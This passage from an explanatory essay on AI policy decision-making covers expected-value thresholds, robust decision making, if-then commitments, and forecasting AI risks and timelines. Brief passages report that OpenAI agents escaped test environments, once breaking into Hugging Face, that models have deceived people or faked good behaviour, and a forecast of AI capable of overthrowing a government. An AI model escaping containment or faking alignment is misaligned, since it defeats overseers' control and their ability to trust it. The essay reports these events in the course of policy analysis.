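|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −£15m | £10.5m | Wait |
| 10% | £10m | £21m | Wait |
| 20% | £60m | £42m | Act now |

Between 8% and 14%, acting now is better than never acting, but waiting is better still. An official who compared the programme only with doing nothing would spend the money too soon.

Delay costs £250 million if the attack is coming and saves £40 million if it isn't. A shorter study might make only £50 million of the loss unavoidable, and then waiting would be better at any probability of attack below about 44%. So the most useful fact may be how quickly the chance to act is disappearing, which technical papers seldom discuss. The quality of the study matters too. If it missed one attack in five but never raised a false alarm, acting now would be better at any probability above 12%.

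Real studies of AI risk can be slow and still inconclusive. In a February 2026 account of its safety policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A government that waited for a study like this could suffer all the harm of delay and still not get an answer.

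The formula also leaves out who bears the gains and losses. It treats a 1% chance of losing £2 billion as no worse than a certain loss of £20 million, although a government may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster it couldn't recover from. To include deaths in *L*, someone has to put a price on them. If *L* is human extinction, the number becomes so large that a tiny probability justifies almost any cost, and the answer depends on a figure nobody can check. *C* is also easy to understate. If the programme took hospital systems offline and cost another £60 million in cancelled operations, the threshold would rise from 8% to 20%.

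It also assumes a yes-or-no choice, but officials can often try something small first. Kalil suggests that governments spend modest amounts on new ideas, more on evaluating the promising ones, and large sums only on those that have passed a rigorous test. The health secretary could secure ten hospitals this month and learn how well the programme works, which would improve the estimate of *e* without leaving every hospital exposed.

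### When nobody agrees on the odds

Sometimes experts can't agree on *p* even roughly, or on how an action would lead to a result. Analysts call this *deep uncertainty*, and they have developed methods for finding options that work reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of the best option for the most likely one. In robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts calculate how an option would perform under many combinations of assumptions, sometimes thousands. They look for the conditions in which it fails, then try to change the option so that it fails less often.

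A very small version fits on one page. Suppose the health secretary could instead spend £5 million on offline backups of patient records, which would avert two-fifths as much of the loss as the full programme. The loss is still £2 billion, and the table shows which of the two would be worth its cost under nine combinations of assumptions.

| Chance of an attack | Full programme averts 10% | Full programme averts 25% | Full programme averts 40% |
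|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Neither | Neither | Backups only |
| 10% | Backups only | Both | Both |
| 30% | Both | Both | Both |

The backups are the safer choice because they are worth their cost in seven of the nine boxes, while the full programme is worth its cost in five. But in the middle box of the bottom row, the full programme gains £110 million on average and the backups only £55 million.

Succeeding in seven of nine boxes doesn't mean a 78% chance of success, because the boxes aren't necessarily equally likely. Someone who thought a 2% chance absurd would delete the top row, and the full programme would then look nearly as dependable as the backups. Whoever chooses the futures strongly influences the result, so these methods shift the argument about probability to which futures to include. Building a model and running it thousands of times can also take months, though an official with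 48 hours could probably fill in nine boxes.

Still, the approach suits some of the evidence on AI. Bengio and colleagues gave no odds on whether progress would slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, but an official could test a policy against all three possibilities without knowing the odds. The approach also encourages plans that change as evidence arrives. Under its long-term plan for flood defences on the Thames, the Environment Agency monitors the sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward larger works if the water rises faster than expected. The health secretary could likewise buy the backups now and agree in advance on what would trigger the full programme.

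### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried a version of this in the *if-then commitments* that the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw singled out. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that a company that promises safeguards at a given level of capability must also delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and so has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

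His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire*, or triggering capability, is a model's ability to coach an attacker who has no relevant expertise but has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If the coaching would give the attacker a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A company that can't do both should not deploy or even keep the model.

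This arrangement lets people argue about costs when nobody is in a hurry. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can agree on the same rule, because the sceptics think it will cost them little beyond the testing. When a decision is needed, officials only have to settle whether the model has crossed the agreed threshold. Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed something similar for governments in their 2024 article, as part of a plan for matching policies to future conditions, and Transformer pointed out the resemblance.

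Determining whether a model has crossed the tripwire is hard. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but that is out of the question. Researchers can substitute a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before anyone has shown that the model has crossed it.

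OpenAI applied a rule of this kind in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model reaches this level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and limited the model's access to networks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that a safe general release would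 need "a little longer" (*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026).

By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The same day, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming but that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Astra was out by 4 September, when *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the release.

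The buffer seems to have worked here, since OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure. But it isn't clear how much the rule influenced that decision. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, once breaking into Hugging Face. Those escapes gave the company other reasons to be careful. OpenAI also wrote the rule and judged its own model. Its framework lets the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

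Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first such framework from an AI company. The policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and Anthropic put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. But the new version in February 2026 dropped the implied promise to pause development if safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, who had explained the idea to policymakers in 2024, led the work on the new version.

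Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were unhappy about the change at first but came to prefer it to keeping a promise the company probably wouldn't honour. They also point out that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors didn't take similar precautions. Karnofsky had recommended such clauses for voluntary commitments and warned that these commitments alone would not keep risks low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still lists the company's recommendations for the whole industry separately.

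Another criticism is that the world has already ignored several tripwires. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems began to deceive people or fake good behaviour, and that models have now done these things or come close. Perhaps that commitment would have set the threshold in the wrong place. But a tripwire with no required response does little, since people can get used to each new capability.

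A government using if-then commitments can avoid some of these problems if someone other than the developer measures the capability and the response is compulsory. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but they let the developers decide much of what triggers a response and what the response is. In the invented case, the health secretary could sign a one-page commitment to release the £40 million within five days if the AI Security Institute found that a model could break into a typical hospital network unaided. The institute would still need the company to give it access to the model.

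### Drafting the document that makes the decision

A signed commitment like that is what Kalil calls a document that makes or implements a decision. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Kalil compares policymakers to a priest whose words marry a couple, because policymakers change things by issuing particular texts. A president signs an executive order, Congress passes legislation, a regulator publishes a proposed rule, and a funding agency invites applications. An adviser should therefore find out which document would have to change and who is drafting it. Kalil, for example, got a line into the State of the Union address by talking to the speechwriter.

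Kalil also describes how a well-intentioned effort can end with a report. Someone new to the White House science office decides to identify the gaps in federal research on a problem, organises workshops, drafts a report, gets other agencies to clear it and puts it online. Kalil sees some value in this but told staff to "think of the end at the beginning", because publishing a report doesn't by itself solve the problem. When Kalil wanted John Holdren, the president's science adviser, to press a cabinet secretary, Kalil would offer to draft the email. For larger matters, Kalil could send the president a decision memo with a box to tick for "yes".

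Kalil was an insider who had 16 years to learn who was writing what, and most AI researchers will never be able to send a president a memo. Kalil also acknowledges that people who are used to getting things done may push a solution without good evidence that it will work. A ready-made document increases that risk, because it is just as easy to sign when the idea is bad.

Congressional staffers nevertheless ask for such documents. In May and June 2023, an advocate from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held 50 to 70 meetings with them about AI risk. The advocate, writing as Orpheus, described the meetings in a dialogue with hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Orpheus was proposing a licensing system for the most advanced models, and many staffers asked whether a draft bill existed. They preferred a short piece of draft legislation to a description of the idea. Orpheus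 had helped write a paper of more than 20 pages and later concluded that it should have been much shorter, that a draft bill would have been worth bringing, and that people take advocates more seriously when they have one.

A proposal to "license advanced AI" leaves open which agency would issue the licences, which models would need one and what would happen to a company that refused. Someone has to answer these questions before a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and a staffer with many other priorities would probably rather correct a draft than write one. Other advocates reached the same conclusion. In *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers*, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy discuss more than 50 of their own meetings and the model bill they were drafting.

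A request for bill text is weak evidence of influence, though. Only about a tenth of the offices Orpheus met were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus also warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, and thinks the main benefit of the trip was finding perhaps four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help. The draft bill might have been most useful in those four offices, and would probably have been set aside in the rest.

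### Advice that narrows the choice

A draft bill usually contains one answer. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, objects to advisers who offer only one answer without admitting it. His book *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four ways for scientists to advise policymakers, which he compares to ways of helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. In American Scientist's account of the comparison, a "pure scientist" explains what makes a healthy diet, and a "science arbiter" answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while an "honest broker" provides information on all the restaurants. Pielke defines the honest broker by "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in *Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis).

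Pielke doesn't think advocacy is wrong. In a podcast transcribed by the University of Colorado (2023), he says it is common and natural for scientists to demand what they want, but that policymakers sometimes need to hear what else they could do. He is more worried about "stealth issue advocates", the term a blog review of the book, *Honest Broker* (2009), reports for scientists who push a preferred policy while denying that politics has affected their judgement. The threshold formula gives them many opportunities to do this. For example, an analyst who leaves the cancelled operations out of *C* makes the hospital programme look worthwhile at 8% instead of 20%, and a reader with 15 minutes will see only the lower figure.

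Narrow advice can also miss the best option. Pielke's examples are substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals and tradable pollution permits for acid rain, which offered ways out of a stalemate. He writes that a science academy loses its chance to suggest such options when it takes one side of an existing argument. He also asks who a publicly funded academy answers to when it campaigns, which would be a fair question to ask of a state body such as the AI Security Institute.

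Advocates arguably do little harm if the decision-maker hears several of them. In the Bush Center's *The Essentials of Making Presidential Decisions*, Keith Hennessey, an economic adviser to President George W. Bush, describes meetings where five to 20 senior officials argue for their preferred options in front of the president. He says the president can get what he needs in about an hour if someone runs the process well. A member of Congress with one overworked staffer on technology can't arrange this. If only one draft reaches that office, it may be the only option anyone considers.

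A better reply is to offer more options and say openly which one the author prefers. The hospital brief could describe doing nothing, the backups, the full programme and waiting for a study, give the cost of each, and then state which one the author recommends and what finding would change that view. It could also disclose the author's interests, as Karnofsky did. British submissions already combine options with a recommendation, so no new format is needed. A lone researcher may not know enough to describe every option fairly, and 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* notes that honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals. Bengio's proposed list of policy options without a recommendation would suit such an organisation, leaving researchers free to argue openly for one of them.

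An author can still rig a list of options by putting their favourite alongside others that nobody would choose. A simple check is to show each option to someone who supports it and ask whether the description is fair. For the hospital programme, the person who wants to spend nothing would read the paragraph on doing nothing before it goes to the health secretary.

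## Turning technical findings into forecasts

Every option in a brief rests on predictions. Newport reduces policy to two of them, one about what the future is likely to be and one about how an intervention will change the likelihood of that future. He complains that policy reports rarely state either one, so the writer and the decision-maker can interpret the same report differently. If the hospital brief warned only that criminals "could" use the new model for a major attack, one health secretary might take this to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance. The action threshold for the £40 million programme was 8%, so the two would make opposite decisions.

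A forecast avoids this by giving the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. A conditional forecast gives the probability if someone takes, or doesn't take, a particular action. Newport's two predictions then become the probability of an attack without the programme and the probability of an attack with it.

### From a test result to a question

Suppose the AI Security Institute reports that a new model broke into a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts. This capability evaluation measures what the model can do in a test, but the health secretary needs to know what criminals will do to real hospitals. That also depends on whether criminals can get the model, how well real hospitals defend themselves, and whether the same criminals would have broken in with older tools.

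The forecaster's first job is to write a question that a stranger could settle. "Will AI cause a major attack on hospitals?" is too vague, because people could disagree about what counts as "cause" and "major". A better question is "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a cyberattack force at least ten NHS trusts in England to cancel non-urgent operations for seven days or more?" The question also needs a resolution rule, which sets out who decides the answer and on what evidence. For example, the answer could be yes only if NHS England has confirmed such an attack in a public statement by 31 March 2028.

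This version doesn't mention AI because investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used. A question that required proof of AI involvement might resolve as "no" after an attack that AI had made possible. The drawback is that this version also counts attacks that had nothing to do with the new model, though the health secretary may not mind, since the programme would protect hospitals against both kinds.

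A precise forecasting question can also be nearly useless. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses one from the forecasting site Metaculus. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the fine print defined parity as performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it gave policymakers very little information.

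Researchers have linked an existing evaluation to the risk of a specific harm. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot virology experiments. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the test.

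Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The timing forecast was therefore wrong almost immediately, but a reader could still use the conditional forecast by replacing the 0.3% with the 1.5%.

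Later evidence also casts doubt on the 1.5%. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. About 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast for the AI group was 27%.

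Before they learned the results, these 77 people also gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A model had by then passed the virology test, so the earlier panel's reasoning would have implied a figure closer to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed and the second question was slightly broader. Still, people who say how an event would change their estimate may not change it that way once the event happens. The trial's result is also a poor guide to what novices could do with AI help now, because today's models are much more capable than those in the trial.

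The second study included estimates of how different results from a future trial would change the forecasts. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An official could ask for a table of similar estimates before commissioning an evaluation, and skip the evaluation if no plausible result would change the decision.

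### Combining several estimates

Once the question is ready, several people should each answer it before seeing anyone else's number. Suppose five forecasters give these answers to the hospital question.

| Forecaster | Chance without the programme | Chance with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| B | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| C | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| D | 25% | 18% | 7 points |
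| E | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Median | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The median is the middle answer. The mean without the programme would be almost 25%, because E's 60% pulls it up. Taking the median of several forecasts usually improves accuracy. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. On the 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

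But taking the median can also discard the best-informed answer. E may be the only person who knows that a criminal group already has the model. Each forecaster should therefore write down a reason for their number, and the group should read the reasons before giving final answers. A student competition described by RAND and held with Metaculus paid for reasons as well as accuracy. The top prize for comments on what could drive events was $1,600, while the most accurate forecaster won $927.

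The tournament's participants rarely persuaded one another, even with money on offer. Parry and colleagues' respondents did move closer to agreement after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The results gave them new evidence, but some may simply have moved towards what others had forecast.

An official with 48 hours to decide may not have time to assemble a human panel, but can ask AI forecasters. These are usually ordinary models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found the best were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which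 ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily have been luck. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the choice of bot matters a good deal. Asking one model five times wouldn't give five independent estimates, because it would probably make the same mistake each time.

### With and without the action

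The median forecasts of 20% and 15% imply that the programme cuts the chance of an attack by five percentage points. This matches the earlier assumption that it would avert a quarter of the loss, so its average gain is still £60 million. With £2 billion at stake, the programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of an attack by two points, and four of the five forecasters expect a larger cut.

The wording of a conditional question can bias the answer. Forecasters asked for the chance of an attack "if the government funds the programme" may reason that ministers would fund it only after seeing alarming intelligence, and so give a higher probability than they would if it were not funded. The programme would then seem to make attacks more likely. To prevent this, question writers can tell forecasters to assume that ministers know only what they know today and decide by tossing a coin.

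Forecasters also need to define "without action". A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make AI controllable as part of making a good product, so a future in which nobody reduces the risk isn't realistic. The definition is easier for hospitals, where "without the programme" can mean that trusts spend what is already in their budgets and receive no new central money.

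Policy measures are often combined. In the biosecurity study, experts put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A minister who could only require the screening couldn't assume it would achieve the whole reduction, and would need a separate forecast for that measure.

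Nobody will be able to check directly whether the programme cut the risk of an attack from 20% to 15%, because only one of the two futures will happen. If the government funds the programme, the chance of no attack in 2027 is 85% if the forecasters are right and 80% if the programme does nothing. After a year without an attack, an official who began with even odds between those two explanations should be about 51.5% confident that the forecasters were right. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take about 900 comparable cases with the programme and 900 without it, assuming the usual trial standards of an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

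The brief should therefore include forecasts of the steps in between, such as whether 80% of trusts will have installed the new software by June, and whether professional testers who could break into eight of ten hospitals before the programme will be able to break into only four afterwards. The results will be known within months, and if they are bad, the government can stop spending.

### Scoring the forecasters

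The most common way to grade forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives an attack a 20% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if there is no attack and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if there is one. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

Squared-error scoring, in which lower scores are better, rewards honesty. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while one who says 10% will average 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17. The better forecaster will score lower over many questions, but the gap is only 0.01 per question and luck can easily hide it.

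Suppose two forecasters each answer a dozen questions about events that each have a 20% chance of happening. One says 20% every time and the other says 10%. The one who says 10% gets the better total score if at most one of the events happens, which has a 27% chance. The better forecaster would need around 170 questions to have a 95% chance of leading.

That calculation assumes the questions are unrelated, but AI questions usually aren't. If models improve faster than expected, a forecaster may be wrong about maths, programming and hacking at once, so a dozen questions may provide only as much evidence as two or three unrelated ones. Rankings can be even less informative. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's AI leaderboard in autumn 2024, 11 of the top 15 places went to people who had forecast only one question.

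### How AI forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

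Several forecasts underestimated AI's progress, some by a wide margin. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models had reached 94% by September.

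Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own among them, but a more systematic source supports his conclusion about the superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Neither group underestimated technology in general, since both were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

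Other forecasts have been accurate. At the start of 2025, a survey's median forecast for the end-of-year FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, which is a problem for the hospital brief. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. In the Active Site trial, however, forecasters expected too much of AI.

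So forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests, but not necessarily how quickly it will change things outside them. This matters for Newport's method because his competition gave entrants a set of forecasts to base their advice on, and an error in one would have carried over into every entry that used it. People writing a brief that relies on generalists could ask technical specialists when a model will be able to break into a hospital network, and ask generalists how criminals and hospital managers will respond. The evidence for splitting the work this way is suggestive at best. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than virologists did, with median forecasts for the AI group of 16% and 40% respectively, but both sets of forecasters were small.

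The brief could also show a simple extrapolation of the recent trend beside the panel's answer. In the tournament, even the combined forecasts didn't clearly beat that method. Doubling every generalist's number to correct for the last 18 months would be a mistake, because the corrected forecasts would be too high if progress slowed.

Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. For a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

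### Presenting a wide disagreement

In November 2026, forecasters who follow AI closely disagreed widely about how soon it would overtake human experts. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

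Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
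| Christiano | AI could overthrow the government | Within a year | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |

Only the last two rows answer the same question, so an average of all four would mean nothing. Even an average of Erdil and Kokotajlo would hide why they differ. Both accept that AI will help with AI research. They disagree about whether better AI could keep producing still better AI from a fixed supply of computer chips, squeezing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to make that likely in the next three years. A brief could put it like this:

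> One specialist puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50%, and another puts it at about 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up AI research without more chips. The measure we recommend is worth adopting at any probability above 10%, so we recommend it whichever specialist is right.

If the measure were worthwhile only above 30%, the last sentence would have to say that the decision depends on this disagreement. The brief should then explain what evidence would help settle it and when that evidence might be available. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed on. Both thought a serious plan was needed, even at the lower probability.

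The brief should also say when each number was produced. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, the group's timelines had shortened only slightly more (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A minister who received the August figures in October would have had the group's latest view shortly before it changed.

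### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should not use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because these estimates are too unreliable. Their case depends on how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting similar events, as a car insurer does with past accidents. But no earlier event resembles extinction by AI, and we can learn little about losing control of a superintelligent machine from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species. Forecasters can calculate other risks from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because physics connects the small impacts they have observed with the large ones they haven't. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the 2022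 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help readers judge their risk estimates either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet telling the two apart by their Brier scores with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts. The tournament's later results support this argument, since forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

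They also argue that a government can legitimately restrict what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, only if it gives them a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept. A number that nobody can explain doesn't meet that standard. And since even a tiny chance of extinction can seem to justify almost any measure, a made-up number could lead a government to stop AI development.

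A reader replied that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself the kind of prediction they had just argued nobody can make reliably. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a view about what governments are entitled to do, and better forecasting wouldn't change it.

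Probabilities are also hard to avoid, because a decision implies one. A health secretary who refuses to spend the £40 million on the hospital programme has acted as if the chance of an attack were below 8%, even if nobody mentioned a number. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are attractive where they exist, but requiring this of every policy would rule out anything that works like insurance. The hospital programme would waste most of its money if the chance of an attack were negligible, but it is clearly worth funding if the chance is 20%.

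Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against near-term questions that someone can check. Criminals have attacked hospitals before, so forecasters can start from how often it happens, and the answer will be known in about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided that the forecasters explain their method and the question measures something that matters. The biosecurity estimates fall in between. Laboratory accidents and past epidemics offer some guidance, but a year without a disaster is 99.7% likely if the annual risk is 0.3% and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%. Experience would take a very long time to show which estimate was right, so an official should treat the fivefold increase as informed opinion.

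Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI's effects will resemble those of other technologies unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. This is the kind of change that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about, and Narayanan says people should take the possibility seriously. Forecasts of such a break before 2029 still depend mostly on judgement, but it will be clear by then whether they were right.

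### Betting on one prediction

Even a very good forecast may have no effect on policy. *Powerless Predictions*, a spring 2025 essay by Leicht, describes a "remarkable disconnect" between detailed forecasts of AI progress and policy work that hardly uses them, even when the forecasters and advocates belong to the same community. Leicht thinks that many people work on predictions and many on advocacy, but almost nobody works out what the predictions should mean for the advocacy.

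Leicht's examples come from the campaigns of 2023 and 2024. Advocates asked for rules based on how much computing power went into training a model, although more efficient methods were already making that a poor measure. Leicht believes this contributed to the veto of SB 1047. The advocates also became closely associated with one US political party and failed to anticipate that its opponents would repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Leicht offers these explanations in hindsight, and the first is incomplete, since technology companies had also fought SB 1047 hard.

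Leicht's proposed remedy is for each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. An organisation that expects AI to displace large numbers of workers before it causes a catastrophe would ally with trade unions, hire people who understand the labour market, and draft measures to protect workers. When layoffs opened a policy window, it would already have a plan and the credibility to present it. If something else happened first, the organisation might become irrelevant. Leicht accepts this risk because other organisations would have made different bets, so somebody would be ready whatever happened.

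Staking an organisation on one prediction may be good advice for a group of campaigners with several funders. It is a problem for someone who advises officials, because an organisation whose survival depends on a prediction has a strong reason not to revise it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their dates repeatedly in 2026, as good forecasters should when the evidence changes, but a group that had hired staff and chosen allies based on the old dates would have found this hard. An official could still use such a group's draft bill and get the probability estimate from someone else. A government department can't make this kind of bet, because it has to deal with whichever problem arises.

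### Forecasting inside government

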